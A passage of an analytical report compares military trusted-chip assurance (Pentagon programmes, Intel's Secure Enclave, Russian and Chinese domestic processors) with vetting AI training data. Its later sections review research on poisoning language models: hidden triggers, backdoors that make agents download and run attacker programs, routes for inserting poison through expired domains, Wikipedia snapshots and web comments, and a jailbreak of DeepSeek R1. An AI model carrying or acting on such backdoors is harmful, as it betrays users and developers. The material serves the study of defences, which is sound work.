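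The last kind of evidence is production data. Commercial plants already collect the data needed for independent checks because their chips must meet very high quality standards, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024). Such data could include which masks and machines the plant used for each wafer and what it measured after each step, so an unexplained mask change or an extra step would stand out.

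The plant under suspicion produces these records, which makes them less trustworthy. Engineers designed them to catch accidents, and an insider who can change a machine's instructions may also be able to change its log. Digital signatures show that nobody altered a record after signing, but not that the record was true when signed. The same applies to signed records of AI training. Production logs also would not expose a Trojan already in the design file.

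Combining the techniques helps if they fail for different reasons. For example, if two independent checks each missed 20% of Trojans, together they would miss 4%. But a very small Trojan built from look-alike cells could escape both imaging and power measurement, so against a skilled attacker the combined miss rate could be close to 20%.

### From prototypes to Secure Enclave

The first contracts were fairly small. Microsoft and IBM received $24.5 million for the first phase of RAMP (Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes), which aimed to let defence companies design chips securely for the newest nodes. The American chip companies Intel and Qorvo received $172.7 million for the second phase of SHIP. For fiscal 2022, the Pentagon requested $509.2 million for its wider trusted microelectronics programme, including $243.2 million for secure design and developing quantifiable assurance.

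RAMP-C, a follow-on programme with Intel, began in autumn 2021. It gave commercial and defence companies early access to 18A, Intel's 1.8 nm-class manufacturing process. Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and Qualcomm joined in the first two phases, and Boeing and Northrop Grumman joined in July 2023. In Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others*, Stu Pann, then head of Intel's foundry business, says the money let companies work with unfinished design tools, "which normally they wouldn't do". In return, Intel learned what potential customers thought of the process. RAMP-C therefore also subsidised Intel's attempt to become a commercial foundry, an attempt the Pentagon needed to succeed.

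In September 2024 Intel announced that it had been awarded up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to expand trusted manufacturing of leading-edge chips for the government (Intel, 2024). The Pentagon oversees the programme (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*). The maximum award is close to the $3.1 billion ceiling on GlobalFoundries' contract for older nodes. Congress required the money to come from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip plants. According to Tom's Hardware, this is why Intel's separate commercial grant fell from a proposed $8.5 billion to $7.86 billion.

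### What the government's stake changed

In August 2025 the government received 9.9% of Intel's shares, then worth $8.9 billion, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). Intel said at the time that about $3.2 billion of the government's payment came from Secure Enclave and that it would still meet its obligations under that programme.

The deal also removed the unmet milestones from Intel's six commercial CHIPS Act projects. The Department of Commerce began to treat a project as complete once Intel had spent the grant money on eligible costs, and decided that Intel had already done so. Intel has received the full $7.865 billion, so Commerce can no longer withhold payment if Intel builds late. The removed milestones were not part of Secure Enclave, however.

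The National Academies committee had suggested a minority stake a year earlier, but in exchange for guaranteed access to a plant's capacity. Shares alone do not guarantee access, but they give the government a financial reason to keep Intel in business, which it lacked when IBM wanted to leave chipmaking. The investment carries considerable risk, because Intel's foundry division lost $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, nearly three times what IBM had expected to lose in a year. The stake does not make the chips more secure, and the government now has to inspect a company whose share price affects the government's own finances.

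### Whether defence chips are in production

Intel (2026) announced the end of RAMP-C on 28 July 2026. It said it had helped make and test early prototypes from defence companies, and that customers could now use Secure Enclave for volume production. It named no defence product, which Tom's Hardware suggests may be due to secrecy.

Starfire, which Intel unveiled the same month, is the best public example of a government chip made on 18A. *Intel's new space-grade Starfire chip is a Panther Lake SoC* (James, 2026) describes it as a chip for the US government that combines an 18A processor with graphics circuits made on the older Intel 3 process. Panther Lake is Intel's commercial laptop processor, so Intel adapted an existing design and avoided much of the cost of a new one. But Starfire is Intel's own product, so its launch does not show that a defence contractor can get its own design made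 in volume.

On 18 November 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company had just signed its first outside customer for 18A (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). Tan did not name the customer, which will use a variant called 18A-P. Taken literally, his statement means that no defence contractor had placed a production order before then. However, Tan may not have been counting Secure Enclave, or the customer may itself be a defence company. The public record in late 2026 therefore contains evidence of tested defence prototypes on 18A, but not of volume production.

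### The 2025 instruction

The Pentagon put the evidence-based approach into policy with Instruction 5200.50, published as the Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) and in force since 27 June 2025. Congress had wanted new security standards for chips by January 2021, and the inspector general's auditors saw a draft instruction on the subject that year. The final version gives military services and agencies three ways to meet their needs:

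- buy from an accredited supplier
- use "evidence-based assurance", the newer name for the approach
- use another risk-based method approved by the head of the service or agency.

The change is smaller than this list suggests because services must still buy custom chips from accredited suppliers "when available". The other two routes therefore matter most for chips that no accredited plant can make. The evidence to consider includes the chip's security features, its test results, protection against counterfeits, the handling of circuit blocks bought from other firms, and whether the supplier is accredited. The instruction sets no minimum score or acceptable probability of tampering. The wording may have changed from "quantifiable" to "evidence-based" because such numbers are hard to produce.

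The instruction also defines trusted microelectronics as chips that work as intended and contain no exploitable vulnerabilities, so a chip from an unaccredited plant can now qualify in principle. Because nobody can prove that a chip has no vulnerabilities, a programme has to decide how much evidence is enough.

### The National Academies' argument

The National Academies committee argued that the Pentagon must choose between secure chips and the most advanced ones, and "cannot have both in the same chip" while foreign companies lead the industry. A leading-edge plant stays current for only three to five years, so its owner must quickly recover the cost of building it and of developing the next process. That requires huge commercial sales, and even raising a military order from 10,000 chips to 100,000 would not be enough. A plant that exists mainly for defence will therefore fall behind those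 that serve mainly commercial customers and run on their terms. The committee concluded that the Pentagon should give up some of its traditional controls and accept more information security risk.

The history of the NSA's own plant and of the IBM and GlobalFoundries contracts fits this argument well. The committee also described how keeping the old rules causes delays. Engineers designed the new GPS chip quickly, but officials then spent years justifying the use of an American plant run by GlobalFoundries or Intel.

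The committee seems to have understated which chips the trusted programme could supply around 2018. It wrote that if the Pentagon had tried to build its own AI supercomputer then, security rules would have limited it to 90 nm chips, the best the programme supported. The 90 nm limit appears to describe the smaller accredited suppliers, since the programme had offered 32 nm chips through IBM and then GlobalFoundries for years. The committee's general point still holds, because 32 nm chips would also have been far behind commercial AI processors.

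The claim that the Pentagon cannot have both security and performance depends on foreign leadership in chipmaking, which could change. In 2022 the United States made no leading-edge logic chips, the kind that process data. The Commerce Department expects the American share to reach 20% by 2030, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025). Intel develops and makes chips with its 18A process in the United States, so foreign ownership is no obstacle there. But Intel still needs commercial customers and a global workforce, so an American lead would ease the conflict without removing it.

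### The case against relaxing the controls

Some of the strongest doubts came from inside the Pentagon. In April 2022 its deputy under secretary for research and engineering told the auditors that nobody could plan a transition to quantifiable assurance until someone had shown that the method could provide the required protection. The effects on cost and schedule were also unknown. The department's research office added that it did not intend the method to replace accreditation, although its earlier documents had said trusted certification was being phased out.

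There were also too few people to do the checking. In April 2021 the NSA declined to co-lead the work because it could not expand its capacity in time. Reviewers from industry and the Pentagon doubted that the department's laboratories could handle every custom chip. If inspectors are overloaded, they can end up relying on the supplier's paperwork rather than on evidence.

Relaxing controls also gives foreign intelligence services more people to tempt or pressure at plants without cleared staff, and most techniques for detecting a recruit's work have known gaps. A buyer can reject a bad chip but cannot make a stolen design secret again.

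Supporters can reply that accreditation also has gaps. The Pentagon's research office told the auditors that quantifiable assurance requires defences against threats that accreditation does not address, so a commercial chip with thorough checks could be safer than an accredited one with few. Supporters can also point out that only 2% of the Pentagon's chips came from accredited suppliers, according to the National Academies, and the rest were already commercial. This is a weaker argument, because that 2% probably includes many of the chips whose failure or theft would do most harm.

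In 2023, a panel of 27 experts under the Air Force's chief scientist, Victoria Coleman, supported using both systems. It recommended more investment in independent checks and a standards board with the NSA, Breaking Defense reported. Coleman called the choice between the systems a false dichotomy, according to Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023). That seems right for chips that an accredited plant can make, because the buyer can add tests to accreditation. It doesn't settle what to do when the only plant good enough is unaccredited. Using a commercial plant may greatly help a drone that must run an AI model on a small battery, but it has little benefit for an encryption chip that works well at 12 nm.

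### What the military gained and gave up

The potential gain in performance is large. The best fully trusted chips in 2023 used a process that was already six to nine years old. Intel unveiled Starfire about half a year after launching the laptop processor on which it is based. Delivery will come later than the announcement, and custom designs will take longer still, but a lag of one or two years now looks achievable. Few programmes will benefit fully, because designing a chip at the newest nodes can cost up to a billion dollars. The National Academies committee thought the Pentagon would struggle to produce competitive designs even if manufacturing were free.

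The loss of assurance is harder to measure. The military gives up some control over who works in the plant and who sees the design, and gets test results and production records in return. To compare the two systems, the Pentagon would need to know how often each lets a Trojan through. Congress took a step toward this by telling the Air Force to define the threats against which to judge both, according to the U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report*. The Pentagon could test this more directly by hiding Trojans in 18A test chips and counting how many the inspectors find. Doing the same at an accredited plant would show whether clearances and guards provide more protection.

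## Home-grown processors for government use in Russia and China

The Pentagon bought only a small share of its chips from trusted suppliers. Russia and China have tried more broadly to replace foreign processors (the chips that run a computer's programs) with domestic ones in ordinary government computers. Both governments feared tampering, but they also wanted protection from sanctions and an industry of their own, so security explains only part of the performance they gave up.

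### Russian designs made in Taiwan

Two Russian companies design processors for desktop computers and servers. MCST, a Moscow company founded in 1992, designs the Elbrus chips, which have their own instruction set (the basic operations a processor can perform). Baikal Electronics licenses its instruction set from Arm, a British company. The state encouraged both through its purchasing. Computer makers that switched to imported chips lost their preference in government purchasing, www1.ru (2023) reported. Some agencies and state-controlled companies bought Elbrus and Baikal machines, but none relied on them for critical servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian-Made Elbrus CPUs Fail Trials, 'A Completely Unacceptable Platform'*.

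The chips were Russian designs, but TSMC made almost all of them in Taiwan on a 28 nm process, according to Urusov (2023), *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard*. The most advanced Russian plant could manage only 90 nm. Buying Elbrus gave a ministry some protection against a backdoor in Intel's designs, but none against a hardware Trojan added during manufacture, because a foreign plant held the finished layout.

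The most detailed published trial came from Sber, Russia's largest bank. In late 2021 its technology arm compared a server containing four Elbrus-8C chips with one it already used, containing two Intel Xeon Gold 6230 chips from 2019. On SPEC CPU 2017, a standard set of test programs for processors, the Russian server was about 2.6 to 3.2 times slower. On a database test, the Intel server processed 1.7 to 3.3 times as many transactions for the same money. Java programs took 23 to 26 times as long to respond on the Russian server.

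The Elbrus server also failed 84% of Sber's 44 functional checks. For example, it had no remote management, and technicians could not easily remove it from its rack. These are faults in the server, not the processor. Sber's engineers had expected the chips to be 20 to 30 times slower on SPEC. Their representative, Anton Zhbankov, said they were "pleasantly surprised that it works at all", but the bank declined to use the chips.

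The Java result probably has more to do with software than with the chip. Elbrus relies heavily on the compiler, the program that translates code into processor instructions, to decide which operations can run at the same time. Few programmers outside Russia have tuned software for Elbrus, and response times improved when engineers did so. The Elbrus-8C's age was also a handicap, as it had been in production since 2016. Sber could not test its successor, announced in 2018, because MCST still could not supply it.

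### What happened when TSMC stopped deliveries

TSMC halted deliveries almost immediately after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In June, Taiwan banned exports to Russia of chips running faster than 25 megahertz, a limit that nearly every modern processor exceeds. Britain had already sanctioned Baikal, so Arm could not license newer designs to it. Urusov writes that moving a chip to another manufacturer is only slightly easier than designing a new one, and American threats of sanctions deterred Chinese plants from making the Russian chips.

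Russian companies built 15,000 desktop computers and 8,000 servers with domestic processors in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's CPU Substitution Plan Hits a Snag*. Maksut Shadayev, the minister for digital development, said they would have built far more if the finished chips had arrived. The processor developer Baikal had ordered more than 200,000 processors and received about 60,000. Its chief executive, Andrey Evdokimov, said in October 2025 that over 150,000 finished or partly finished chips were still in Taiwan and that Baikal had not got its money back, according to www1.ru's *Taiwan's TSMC "Threw" Russian Processor Developer Baikal in 2022* (2025).

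Prices of Russian processors roughly doubled in early 2023. Baikal tried packaging chips in Russia, which TSMC had previously done for it, and about half were defective, according to TechSpot's *Russia's primary chipmaker is struggling with a defect rate*. In late 2024 a deputy industry minister announced that Baikal supplies had resumed, partly with chips that had been stuck abroad (TrendForce's *Russia Reportedly Resumes Baikal-S Processor Production Despite Sanctions* (2024)). Evdokimov's figures a year later suggest that few of the original chips reached Russia.

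### China's approved lists

China also applies its rules through government purchasing, but they are stricter. On 26 December 2023 the government told agencies above township level to require "safe and reliable" processors and operating systems when they buy computers. On the same day the state testing agency, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, published a list of 18 processors, six operating systems and 11 databases that met the requirement, Data Center Dynamics reported. Fortune (2024) noted that the list contained no foreign processors.

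The agency has since added grades. *从安全可靠测评名单，看国产处理器真实水位* (陶, 2026) analyses the September 2026 list, the first to give general-purpose processors the top grade, level III. For that grade, examiners check whether the key stages of design and production take place in China, whether the company holds the rights to its technology, whether supply is secure, and whether the company has disclosed known risks. Most of these are facts about the supplier, so the grade resembles American accreditation more than a search for hidden circuits. Approval lasts three years.

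Huawei's Kunpeng 950 server chip reached level III, as did two chips from Loongson, a company that grew out of state research at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Chips from Hygon and Zhaoxin, which use the same x86 instruction set as Intel and AMD, reached level II. The list now also covers chips for training and running AI models, with Huawei's Ascend 950 at level II and Baidu's Kunlun M100 at level I. ITBear's *浪潮计算机携手芯片伙伴通过安全可靠测评认证，实力锻造AI算力产业先发优势* (2026) reported that category in June, when the agency published the previous list, although 陶 treats it as new in September.

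Under this policy, China's central government buying office ordered 4,496 desktop computers in August 2026, using six domestic chip lines, on a budget of 22.48 million yuan, or 5,000 yuan each (快科技's *六大国产CPU同台竞技！央采大单结果揭晓* (2026)). Hygon supplied the processors for 2,059 of them, more than any other company. Its chips have a lower grade than Loongson's, but they can run existing x86 software. That may explain Hygon's lead, though the buying office could also have set the shares in advance.

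### How far Loongson is behind

Independent testers have examined Loongson's chips more closely than most other Chinese processors. Loongson launched the 3A6000, a four-core desktop chip, in late 2023. Its estimated lag behind Western chips depends heavily on the test. In the table, the lag is the time from the Western chip's launch to the Loongson chip's launch.

| Loongson chip | Test | Western chip compared | Lag |
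|---|---|---|---|
| 3A6000 | SPEC CPU 2006, official Chinese laboratory | Similar to Intel's four-core chip of 2020 | Three to four years |
| 3A6000 | File compression and video encoding, independent | Similar to AMD's Zen 1 of 2017 | Six to seven years |
| 3A6000 | SPEC CPU 2017, one task at a time, independent | Slower than Intel's Core i5-6600K of 2015 | More than eight years |
| 3B6600, due in 2027 | SPEC CPU 2006, company estimate | Close to Intel's 12th generation of 2021 | Five to six years |

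The official result is the least reliable guide to present-day work. Tom's Hardware's *Loongson* pointed out that the organisation behind SPEC had retired the 2006 tests five years earlier. The two independent results, both from the hardware site Chips and Cheese, differ partly because the compression and video test used all four of the processor's cores, which can each work on a separate task, while the SPEC test used only one. The video software also contains code written for particular processors, which the SPEC tests exclude. For ordinary desktop work, a lag of six to eight years or somewhat more seems a fair estimate.

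Newer chips haven't closed the gap. In early 2026 the Linux site Phoronix found Loongson's 12-core 3B6000 about a third as fast overall as AMD's six-core Ryzen 5 9600X, though it matched the AMD chip on one image-rendering test, according to Tom's Hardware. Loongson's chips compare better in servers, because server work is easier to divide among many cores. *龙芯中科GPU芯片9A1000在境内高自主工艺线流片，全链条自主计算体系加速成型* (中华网, 2026), a promotional article, cites an official laboratory test in which a server with two 64-core Loongson chips outperformed Intel's 40-core Xeon Platinum 8380 from 2021.

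### Separating the causes

Most of Loongson's deficit comes from its clock speed, the number of steps the chip takes each second. The 3A6000 runs at 2.5 gigahertz, and the fastest Intel and AMD chips run at more than 5. Loongson's engineers have clearly learned to design a good core, because the 3A6000 nearly matched Intel and AMD chips when testers held them all to 2.5 gigahertz. It scored 4.8 on SPEC's integer tests, against 5.0 for AMD's Ryzen 9 7950X and 4.9 for Intel's Core i9-14900K, Tom's Hardware reported.

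The instruction set accounts for much less. Chips and Cheese counted 10.6% more instructions on Loongson than on x86 chips for the same integer work. The instruction set is a bigger problem for software, because programmers must adapt each program or have it translated as it runs. Hu Weiwu, Loongson's chairman, acknowledged in June 2026 that independent Chinese processors had poor performance and a weak software base (陆 (2026), in *我国在自主指令集领域发起的首个综合性开源社区启动*).

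Sanctions limit which plants Loongson can use and which machines those plants can buy. Since October 2022 the United States has barred its companies and citizens from helping Chinese plants make chips at 16 nm or below. TechInsights' teardown, *Loongson 3A6000 CPU Advanced CMOS Process Analysis*, suggests that the Chinese foundry SMIC made the 3A6000 on a 12 nm process. A 12 nm process can't by itself explain the whole deficit, because the 14 nm Intel chip in Sber's trial could reach 3.9 gigahertz. SMIC's process may be slower than its name implies, or Loongson may have designed the chip for low speeds. The published tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

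Both companies are also short of money. Loongson lost 454 million yuan in 2025 on revenue of 635 million yuan (about $90 million), and in the first half of 2026 its research spending equalled 91% of its revenue, according to DoNews' *龙芯中科*. MCST had revenue of about $25 million in 2017. As the previous cases showed, designing a single chip at the newest nodes can cost several times either company's annual revenue.

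The remaining cause of the lag is the security rules themselves, but there is little evidence of their effect. IT之家's *龙芯中科胡伟武：通用 CPU 3B6600、7A3000 即将回片* (2026) reported that Loongson is making the 3B6600 on what it calls a "high-autonomy" domestic process, which lengthens design and production. The company sent the design to the plant in the second quarter of 2026 and expected the first chips in the fourth. This kind of delay amounts to months, while the total lag is six years or more. The security rules are also not the only reason for the delay, since a company under threat of sanctions would have good reason to use a domestic plant anyway.

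Elbrus gives a cleaner comparison because, before 2022, MCST could use TSMC's plants and no security rule required it to manufacture in Russia. Its Elbrus chips were still several times slower than Intel's. A small budget and an unusual instruction set were apparently enough to cause that gap.

These lags are therefore better evidence of what happens when a government excludes the leading companies altogether. They are weak evidence about a trusted regime that vets a leading company's staff and inputs, because such a regime would keep the company's designers, customers and software. The United States could require domestic AI models with little loss of capability because its own companies make the strongest ones. A country without a leading developer would be closer to Russia's position.

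### A large protected market and a small one

China had much more business to redirect than Russia did. Intel made 27% of its $54 billion in sales there in 2023, and AMD 15% of its $23 billion, according to Capital Brief. Government computers account for only part of those sales, but banks, energy companies and telecoms operators also use the approved list. The demand supports several rival suppliers with different instruction sets, so one company's failure would not leave the state without processors. It also helps sustain Chinese plants that can make the chips. In June 2026 Hygon presented a server processor with 128 cores (Mujtaba 2026, *Hygon's 128-Core & 512-Thread C86 CPU Targets Intel Xeon*).

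Russia's market was large enough to fund processor designs but not a modern chip plant, and a single decision in Taiwan cut off most of the supply. China's larger, protected market has given the government a choice of usable processors, but they don't match the best from Intel and AMD, and the protection has not made Loongson profitable.

A Russian company, Tramplin Electronics, plans to sell processors called Irtysh, which use Loongson's instruction set under licence. In April 2026 Russia's industry ministry questioned whether they were distinct from Loongson's own chips, according to Frontier India's *China’s LoongArch Vulnerability Raises Questions Over Russia’s Irtysh Processors*. If the ministry's suspicion is right, Russia will depend on a Chinese designer instead of a Taiwanese plant.

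### Whether the domestic chips were safer

No public independent study shows that Elbrus, Baikal or Loongson chips are less likely to contain a Trojan than Intel's or AMD's. It is reasonable to think they are, at least for the government that commissions them, because a foreign intelligence service has less opportunity to influence the design. But nobody has published the inspections needed to test this, and the Chinese grades do not provide them.

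Independent researchers have found serious accidental flaws. In August 2026 a team at CISPA, a German computer security centre, presented LoongLeak, a flaw in Loongson processors. One instruction can leave part of its result undefined, and that part may contain data left over from another program. The researchers used the flaw to recover disk encryption keys and pieces of password records, even from inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that should be isolated from its host. They found no sign that anyone had planted the flaw. Loongson issued a countermeasure for the 3A6000 that slows the chip by at most about 1.4%.

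About a month later, a version of the 3A6000 received China's top security grade. A chip can therefore earn the highest grade for domestic control after outsiders have found a serious weakness in its design, though the examiners may have known about the flaw and accepted the countermeasure.

Western chips have similar problems. CISPA researchers also found a flaw in five generations of AMD processors that lets an attacker break into virtual machines the hardware is supposed to protect. Counting known flaws would not settle which side's chips are safer, because researchers have studied Intel and AMD chips for much longer. The CISPA team found undocumented instructions in Loongson's hardware, and an outside buyer such as the Russian government would have to investigate them before trusting Irtysh.

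## Experiments on how little poisoned data a language model needs

Governments adopted trusted foundries without any public measurement of how often a Trojan would get past them. Researchers can measure the equivalent for language models by poisoning a training set, training a model on it and seeing what the model does. Their results give a rough idea of how much poisoned text a vetted-data regime would have to keep out.

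### Poison that survives post-training

Pretraining a model from scratch is expensive, so early experiments mostly poisoned the smaller datasets used in later training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) and tested whether the effect outlasted post-training. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then gave each model ordinary post-training on clean data.

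The researchers tried four attacks, each on separate models. In three, a trigger made the model write gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and gave the model a false belief or a preference for one product over its rival. All the attacks except the one involving harmful requests survived post-training to a measurable degree. The gibberish attack was the strongest and worked on up to 100% of prompts. It still worked when poison made up only 0.001% of the training text.

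For a frontier model trained on 100 trillion tokens, the corpus size that Banerjee and Aarne assume, 0.1% would be 100 billion tokens, as much as the whole training set in this experiment. If attackers need to poison a fixed share of the corpus, developers become safer as they collect more clean text, because it dilutes the poison. Zhang and colleagues could not test whether attackers need a fixed share, because they trained every model on the same amount of text.

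### Why 250 documents were enough at every size

A year later, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute ran that test. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. They also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each set and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

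The poisoned documents trained the model to write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers had each model continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 meant the writing had visibly broken down. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

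The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of the training set this was for each model size. The last column shows how many documents the attacker would have needed if success depended on poisoning the same share of the training set as in the smallest model.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed to keep a share of 0.0035% |
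|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion parameters | 40 billion | 0.0011% | About 830 |
| 7 billion parameters | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 2,900 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 5,400 |
| Hypothetical frontier model | 100 trillion | 0.0000004% | About 2.1 million |

The last row is a calculation, not an experimental result. If the attack had required a fixed share of the training data, an attacker would have had to plant about 5,400 documents to poison the 13-billion-parameter model, but 250 were enough. A safety rule based on share can therefore be misleading. If at most 0.001% of a 100-trillion-token corpus is bad, the corpus could still contain a billion bad tokens, over 2,000 times what this attack used. Checking a random sample of the corpus would not help much, because even a very large sample would probably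 contain none of the 250 documents.

The likely explanation is that two effects roughly cancel out. A larger model is trained on more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but it also needs fewer examples to learn.

Zhang and colleagues' earlier results also look consistent with an attack needing a fixed amount of poison. Their gibberish attack clearly worked with 1 million poisoned tokens, or 0.001% of the training set, but not with 100,000. Souly and colleagues found a threshold within this range, between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens. The agreement is rough because the two teams used different documents and measured success at different stages of training.

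Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In their fitted curve, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size *n*. As *n* goes from 1,000 to 100,000, log log *n* rises only from about 1.9 to 2.4.

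### Limits of the 250-document result

Gibberish is about the simplest thing an attacker could teach a model to produce, and an analyst would notice it at once. The models were also small, and the largest training set was nearly 400 times smaller than the frontier corpus that Banerjee and Aarne assume.

The models in the main experiment had no post-training, so it is unclear whether the backdoor would have reached users. In a separate test on a different model, Souly and colleagues planted the language-switching backdoor and then trained the model to answer German questions in English, which almost eliminated the backdoor. However, they knew exactly what behaviour they had planted, and a developer who didn't know what the backdoor did could not write such precise corrections.

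The fixed count may not apply to every kind of poisoning. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studied a fine-tuning attack and found that its success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which the effect of poison scales differently under different conditions, so both results could be right. Assuming a fixed count seems sensible when planning a defence, because it is the worse case for a developer with a huge corpus.

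### Backdoors that make an agent act

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more dangerous behaviour in agents, which are models that run commands on a user's computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a program the attacker chose. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, again with 0.1% poison, and used only clean data for post-training.

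One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text that the victim's own files might contain, so the attacker would not need access to the victim's computer. The researchers counted a prompt as a success if the agent produced the harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts. With ordinary text as the trigger, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With the rare string, it reached only 10.5%.

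Ordinary testing would not have revealed the poisoning. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and the largest ones scored 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

This attack used about 500,000 short poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the corpus, which is far more than 250. When the researchers cut that to 2,500 in a single training run, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts. They did not test the smaller amounts with the ordinary-text trigger, which might have remained more effective.

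The experiment also used a corpus of fixed size, so it can't show whether a larger one would dilute the attack. If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, an attacker needs about 500,000 however much clean text the developer collects. If success depends on the poisoned share of the corpus, a 100-trillion-token corpus would require about 500 million. A state could plausibly publish half a million short documents, but getting 500 million into the corpus unnoticed would be much harder. Varying the corpus size while holding the number of poisoned documents constant would help settle which is true.

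### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Hu and colleagues' results suggest that larger models are more vulnerable. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) reports a similar trend for models that write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. A backdoor in such a model could put a hardware Trojan into a chip design. The average success rate of three fine-tuning attacks rose from 79% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 94% in one with 14 billion.

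A subtler kind of poisoning showed the opposite trend. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues trained models to favour one company over a competitor, using pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. After clean post-training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, but one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Perhaps ordinary conversations in post-training weaken a general opinion but don't affect the response to a rare trigger, because the trigger never appears in them. The models in these experiments are all far smaller than frontier models, so neither trend can safely be used to predict how a frontier model would respond.

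### Getting poison into a training set

The training experiments start with the poison already in the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined whether an attacker could put it there. Many public datasets are only lists of web addresses, because storing and sharing the content would be expensive or break copyright rules. Developers download the content later, sometimes years after the curators chose it. By then some domain names have expired and other people can buy them, so an address that led to a harmless picture may now lead to something else.

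The researchers studied ten such datasets, mostly of captioned images. They calculated that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, each of which lists hundreds of millions of images. They also bought a few domains, and the traffic to them showed that people were still downloading even the older datasets.

Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. Editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before they do preserves it. Zhang and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. They calculated that the altered text would make up 0.27% of the corpus from which they drew their training text, nearly three times the share of poison they used.

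Dataset maintainers can publish a hash of each item so that developers can detect changes, and six of the ten did so after the researchers warned them. But web content also changes for innocent reasons. About 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed noticeably within a year, and the researchers found nothing malicious among those they checked. A developer who rejected every changed image would have lost nearly half the dataset. The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison two of the datasets, and found none.

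Graf and colleagues studied an easier route, the comment sections of other people's websites. They simulated the attack on real web pages and estimated the chance that a poisoned comment would end up in a training set:

- 3.4% of pages had comments.
- On those pages, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived when software extracted the text.
- Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the filters for language and quality.

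Multiplying these gives about 0.13%. An attacker would have to try nearly 200,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the corpus. Most of those 200,000 pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments.

The estimate probably makes the attack look easier than it is, because it treats every comment section as open to the attacker and ignores moderators who delete spam. The inserted comments also averaged about 38 words, while the poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues were much longer and consisted mostly of gibberish. Placing 250 short comments on otherwise normal pages may not have the same effect. The same researchers found that another kind of outside content, text in automated advertisements, almost never reaches a training set because the software that collects pages doesn't capture it.

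### The DeepSeek R1 case

The best-known claim of poisoning outside a laboratory concerns DeepSeek R1, and the primary account is a blog post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025), *Poison in the Pipeline*. Pliny kept a public code repository of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's guardrails, for more than 25 models. In January 2025 it emerged that R1 would drop its guardrails if a user asked it to look up Pliny's work and follow the example. Figueroa and Pliny report that this worked without a live internet connection and conclude that R1 had learned the jailbreaks during training.

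That conclusion is an inference from the model's behavior. The post describes no inspection of the training data and no confirmation from DeepSeek. It also reports no control test, such as making the same request with an invented name in place of Pliny's. If R1 had still dropped its guardrails, the wording of the request would have been a better explanation than the repository.

Live search can produce similar behaviour. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports that, at about the same time, Pliny claimed to have jailbroken another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, by getting its search tool to fetch text that Pliny had put online months earlier. The R1 account rules out live search but doesn't explain how anyone checked.

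R1's training data may well have included a popular public repository, which could have made the jailbreak easier. But Banerjee and Aarne go too far in presenting the case as an established backdoor. The case is weak evidence that poisoning has worked on a widely used model, and it doesn't show how much text an attacker would need.

### What filters and audits can catch

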